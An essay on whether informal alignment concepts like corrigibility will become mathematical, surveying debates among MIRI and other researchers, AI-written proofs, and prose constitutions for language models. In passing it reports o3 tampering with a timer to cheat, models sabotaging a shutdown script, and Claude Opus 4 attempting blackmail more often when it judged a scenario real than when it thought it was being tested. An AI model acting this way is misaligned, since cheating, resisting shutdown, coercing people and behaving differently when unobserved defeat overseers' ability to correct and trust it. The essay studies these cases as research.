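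Thorstad argues that language models are much less prone to such behaviour than earlier systems, because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it said no. But when METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it said no ten times out of ten. Tampering with a timer is far less serious than the catastrophes that worry Thorstad's opponents, but this shows that a model can know what people want and still do something else. Thorstad therefore can't use a model's good answers as evidence that it will act on them, and observing its behaviour is a better test than asking it.

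## Are informal alignment frameworks an early stage or a lasting form?

Researchers still state most claims about alignment in plain words. Some expect the concepts in those claims to get exact mathematical definitions eventually, as effective calculability did. Others think alignment will always use concepts such as "agent" and "goal" without defining them exactly, much as negligence law uses "reasonable care".

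### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* that informal frameworks are an early stage. His example was causation. For centuries philosophers discussed how anyone can learn what causes what, and some thought it was impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds.

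Suppose we watch two coins and a bell without knowing how they are connected. The coins land independently, but whenever the bell rings, at least one shows heads. So among the tosses when the bell rang, tails on one coin means heads on the other. If the bell influenced either coin, the two coins would normally be related across all the tosses. They aren't, so the coins must influence the bell and not the other way round.

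Muehlhauser expected the problems of building a safe AI to take the same route, but admitted that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. He thought some very sophisticated thinkers were wrong, for subtle reasons, to call it a perfect theory of learning from experience. A similar mistake, he thought, could be fatal in an AI that improves itself.

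Adam Shimi wrote in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that most of the field had given up on this formal route. He argued that the formalization might be impossible or take too long, and that if the first powerful AIs are neural networks, developers need to align those, not write a perfect AI from scratch. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that nobody had proposed formalizing all of philosophy. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI, and had immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Bensinger argued that people who are confused about whether chess is computable are in a bad position to look for good chess programs.

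This explains why the puzzles were worth studying, but it doesn't answer the point about time. Bensinger himself said that MIRI had moved into other work mainly because its researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before. Causation took centuries to formalize, and a theory of alignment could come after advanced AI has been built.

### The argument from untested situations

Another argument for the early-stage view doesn't depend on history:

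1. A very capable AI will face situations that nobody could test beforehand, and its first serious failure might be impossible to reverse.
2. So good test results aren't enough, and developers need a guarantee that covers the untested situations.
3. Only exact concepts can support such a guarantee.
4. Therefore alignment needs exact concepts, and its informal ones are temporary.

Developers can make an AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, but trial and error can't show that something works every time. The claim "This AI will never resist correction" covers cases that nobody has listed. The claim that no method solves Hilbert's decision problem also covered unlisted cases, and Turing had to define "method" to prove it.

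Abram Demski, then at MIRI, described what a realistic guarantee might look like. Experts in computer security look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely, rather than trying to predict exactly what attackers will do. With five independent assumptions that are each 99 per cent likely, for example, the argument has about a 95 per cent chance of holding. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. A theory of ideal agents is at least one step away from a trained neural network, and it's hard even to state such assumptions about the network, let alone be 99 per cent sure of them.

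A separate problem with the last step of the argument is that alignment may never get exact concepts, even if it needs them. Psychiatrists would also benefit from an exact concept of depression, but they still don't have one.

### The frameworks that nobody remembers

Causation, computability and information all became mathematical, but they are a biased sample of informal concepts. Almost every formal theory began informally, so a list of formal theories makes informal work look like a first stage. For alignment, we need to know how often informal frameworks later become formal.

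Suppose that out of 100 informal frameworks, 10 became mathematical theories, 40 stayed informal and useful, and people abandoned the other 50. Someone who looks back from the ten theories finds that all of them started informally. But a new informal framework would have only a 10 per cent chance of joining them. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted.)

Some informal frameworks are abandoned without ever being formalized, and these are easy to forget. For well over a thousand years, European doctors explained illness as an imbalance between blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile, and this theory guided diagnosis and treatment in great detail. In the eighteenth century, chemists explained both burning and rusting by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Neither framework was an early version of a mathematical theory. Some alignment concepts may also be abandoned,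 in which case they are neither an early stage nor a lasting form.

The same bias affects examples of informal concepts that lasted. "Species" and "reasonable care" survived, so they can't show that informal concepts usually survive. A fairer test would be to trace what became of every technical term in, say, a psychology textbook from 1900.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to expect that a theory of agents would *not* become mathematical in the way MIRI seemed to hope. His argument was roughly this:

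1. Momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity. Fitness is just as useful a concept, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because the answer depends on the whole organism and its environment.
2. Intelligence is more like fitness than like momentum. Brains are messy, and so are the neural networks that come closest to imitating them.
3. Therefore we shouldn't expect a simple and powerful theory of rational agents.

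He called the opposite expectation "realism about rationality".

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, rejected the first premise. She argued that fitness normally has a precise definition and that biologists study it with mathematics all the time, although any particular organism is complicated. Similarly, there can be a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Ngo replied that one could also define intelligence as average performance on a wide range of tasks, but this wouldn't explain how intelligence works. He said that mathematical models of evolution are true but "don't help you build better birds".

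Kosoy's best answer was cryptography. In the 1960s, people might have said that codes were too messy for theory to help design them. Cryptographers still can't prove outright that their codes are secure, but they have shown that many different codes are secure if a few conjectures about which calculations are hard are true. This is a good example of theory providing safety without predicting everything. But cryptographers design a code so that their proof will apply to it, whereas developers train a neural network first and study it afterwards.

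Shah thought that Darwin's central idea would have had little influence on biology or medicine without the mathematics. He is partly right about biology. By 1900 most biologists accepted that species have common ancestors, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause of change until population geneticists made the case for it. In medicine, he seems to be wrong about at least one important example. Doctors who warn that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria rely on Darwin's four premises without needing equations. Shah found this example somewhat persuasive, though he thought people would eventually have worked it out without the theory, after more deaths.

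More generally, he argued that people can't build very far on imprecise ideas. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because the circuits almost never make errors. If each layer of reasoning were right only 90 per cent of the time, a conclusion that depended on ten layers would be right about 35 per cent of the time. Shah thought that MIRI's theories would have to influence machine learning, which would have to influence the design of an advanced AI, and that this was too many layers. Daniel Filan, another researcher, pointed out that engineers can design each layer to tolerate faults in the one below, just as computers can tolerate a failed transistor. But they need some idea of how large the faults are to do this.

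Demski agreed with Ngo that rationality is more like fitness, but didn't think this made the research less worthwhile. Evolutionary theory explains why animals have so much in common, even without the kind of equation Ngo wanted. Biologists have also built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. A theory of agents would be worth having even if it were only as good as evolutionary theory.

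After reading Demski's reply, Ngo restated his objection. One animal can be fitter than another even if there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal. Similarly, one AI can be more intelligent than another even if "perfectly rational agent" makes no sense, and researchers who start from perfect rationality may learn little about real systems. Demski partly agreed, but said that much of MIRI's work was about how to reason with limited computing power. The restated objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether mathematics is useful in general. It applies to the first theorems on power-seeking, which covered only optimal agents.

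### Does confusion go away?

In *confusion isn't going away*, Kaarel Hänni gives a different reason to expect informal thinking to last. He grants that people become less confused about any particular question, but argues that their interests grow with their understanding. They seek out whatever still confuses them, because that is where they have something to work out. Mathematics and technology supply endless new puzzles, so people may never become less confused about the questions that interest them at the time.

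Hänni suggests imagining understanding as a blob that expands in a space with a huge number of dimensions, where people only partly grasp the things near its surface. In three dimensions, 27 per cent of a ball's volume lies within the outer tenth of its radius. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99 per cent does. So the ball could grow forever and almost all of it would still be near the surface. Hänni uses this mainly to illustrate his view, not to argue for it.

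He also thinks it's useful that concepts can take on new meanings, as "polyhedron" and "mother" did, so a perfectly clear language would be a handicap. He still calls becoming less confused about particular things a central human project.

Hänni's argument is compatible with mathematicians eventually formalizing every concept that alignment researchers use today. That might be enough if researchers only had to make one kind of AI safe. But if each new generation of AI raises new questions, they will always have to rely on some concepts that nobody has formalized yet.

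Alignment researchers also disagree about what it means if nobody can formalize a concept. One told Shimi that anyone who has really understood something should be able to formalize it without much further effort, so failing to do so is a warning sign. The researcher suggested testing your understanding of a property by seeing whether you could write a computer program that has it, even a useless one. Shimi answered that how clear a concept has to be depends on what people want to do with it, and that ideas such as deception and convergent goals had been valuable before anyone could fully formalize them. He agreed, though, that someone who had *completely* understood a concept could write it as a program.

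The test assumes that a manageable definition exists. If agency is like fitness, someone could understand it very well and still fail the test, just as a biologist can explain why dark moths did well in Manchester without being able to program a general formula for fitness. Failure is a better warning sign for a concept like corrigibility, which designers want to build into a machine, than for one they use only to describe machines.

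### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI, Claude. The next day experts certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

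The experts had to check the proof and also confirm that it proved the right statement. They could confirm this because specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If an AI proved that some system is corrigible, people could check the logic in the same way, but they would have no agreed statement of corrigibility to compare with what the AI had proved.

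Even in mathematics, proofs don't always match their descriptions. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why people should run several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

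People can also verify a proof without understanding it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks don't explain Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a 265-page draft explanation, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Not understanding a proof matters less for safety than for mathematics, because people can rely on a guarantee without following its proof, as long as they understand exactly what it guarantees.

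If AI can prove almost anything that someone states precisely, the difficult part may be finding the right thing to state. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that took only a few pages to prove once he had done the harder work of finding the right definitions. He quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who thinks nobody can find good definitions by pure thought and that mathematicians have to look for problems that require a new concept. In *The Second Machine Turn*, Asvin G. (2025) doubts that AI will automatically supply the concepts. A neural network might detect that two areas of mathematics have something in common without turning the similarity into a definition that others can use.

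Alignment researchers argued about this in a 2026 discussion of "theory uplift", the use of AI mathematicians to speed up theoretical work on safety. The optimists predicted that AI would soon solve well-specified problems better than almost any mathematician, but would take longer to automate AI research. During that gap, they thought, researchers might be able to verify AI systems faster than developers could improve them, if someone built good tools for writing specifications.

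A critic replied that the bottleneck comes earlier, because nobody has a systematic way to turn philosophical problems into mathematical ones. The critic added that there are very few precise problems whose solutions would excite economists or physicists, and almost none whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. The optimists answered that easier proofs also help people choose definitions, because researchers can propose one, have an AI work out its consequences, and discard it quickly if they are absurd.

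Some of the work on corrigibility supports the optimists. Researchers needed algebra to discover that an AI with the wrong kind of compensation would arrange its own shutdown, and an AI mathematician could presumably have found this within minutes. But a proof can reveal a bad definition only if people recognize its conclusion as bad. The ENCODE geneticists could not have learned from a theorem that readers would take "functional" to mean "useful to the organism".

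When proofs are easy to produce, people may also settle on definitions too early. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large project to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Alignment researchers have more reason to worry because, unlike mathematicians, they don't have generations of experience with their concepts.

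### Principles in ordinary English

A machine doesn't always need a formal specification to do roughly what people want. When Muehlhauser wrote in 2013, it was natural to assume that programmers would have to specify an AI's goals in code, which seemed to require exact definitions. Developers now train language models on written principles. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic explains in ordinary English how the model should weigh things like honesty, helpfulness and human oversight, and lists only a few absolute prohibitions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI explains, with many examples, which instructions take priority when they conflict. Neither company defines "honest" or "harmful" mathematically, yet their models can often apply these words sensibly to situations that the documents don't mention.

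But prose can't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timer, then wrote that this wasn't what its user wanted. Nobody could prove that a model will always follow a paragraph of English, because the paragraph doesn't settle what counts as following it in every case. A formal definition would give developers something to prove, but it wouldn't be a guarantee either, because they would still have to train a network to satisfy it and then prove that they had succeeded.

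Developers can use exact rules for some things and prose for the rest. The models that sabotaged Palisade's shutdown script could do so because they had permission to edit it. Ordinary software can enforce a rule against editing one file, and developers can write that rule without defining "corrigible". But such a rule covers only the methods of resistance that somebody has thought of.

If alignment relies on prose, people will have to refine its standards case by case, as judges refined reasonable care. AI developers are in some ways better placed to do this than judges were. Courts waited decades for enough cases, while AI users constantly produce new ones. A developer can also rewrite its principles and retrain its models without waiting for an appeal. But it has no authority over its competitors, so one company can ignore a mistake that another has corrected.

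It's less clear that developers get the benefit of published reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI explain many of their principles, but judges also explain their decisions in particular cases. Training changes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody writes down why a particular answer changed. The model can give a reason for its answer, but that may not be the real reason.

The cases that developers collect in tests may also be misleading, because a model may behave differently outside them. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail far more often when it said that the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Judges deciding cases about haystacks don't have this problem, because damp hay heats up in the same way whether or not it is being observed.

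Finally, people have to survive the mistakes. So far they have, and developers have been able to correct models that cheated on tests or ignored instructions, much as the Supreme Court corrected Holmes's rule about railway crossings. But a capable AI that resisted correction might leave no one able to decide the next case. Refining standards case by case would help least with that kind of failure, which is also where a guarantee would be most useful.
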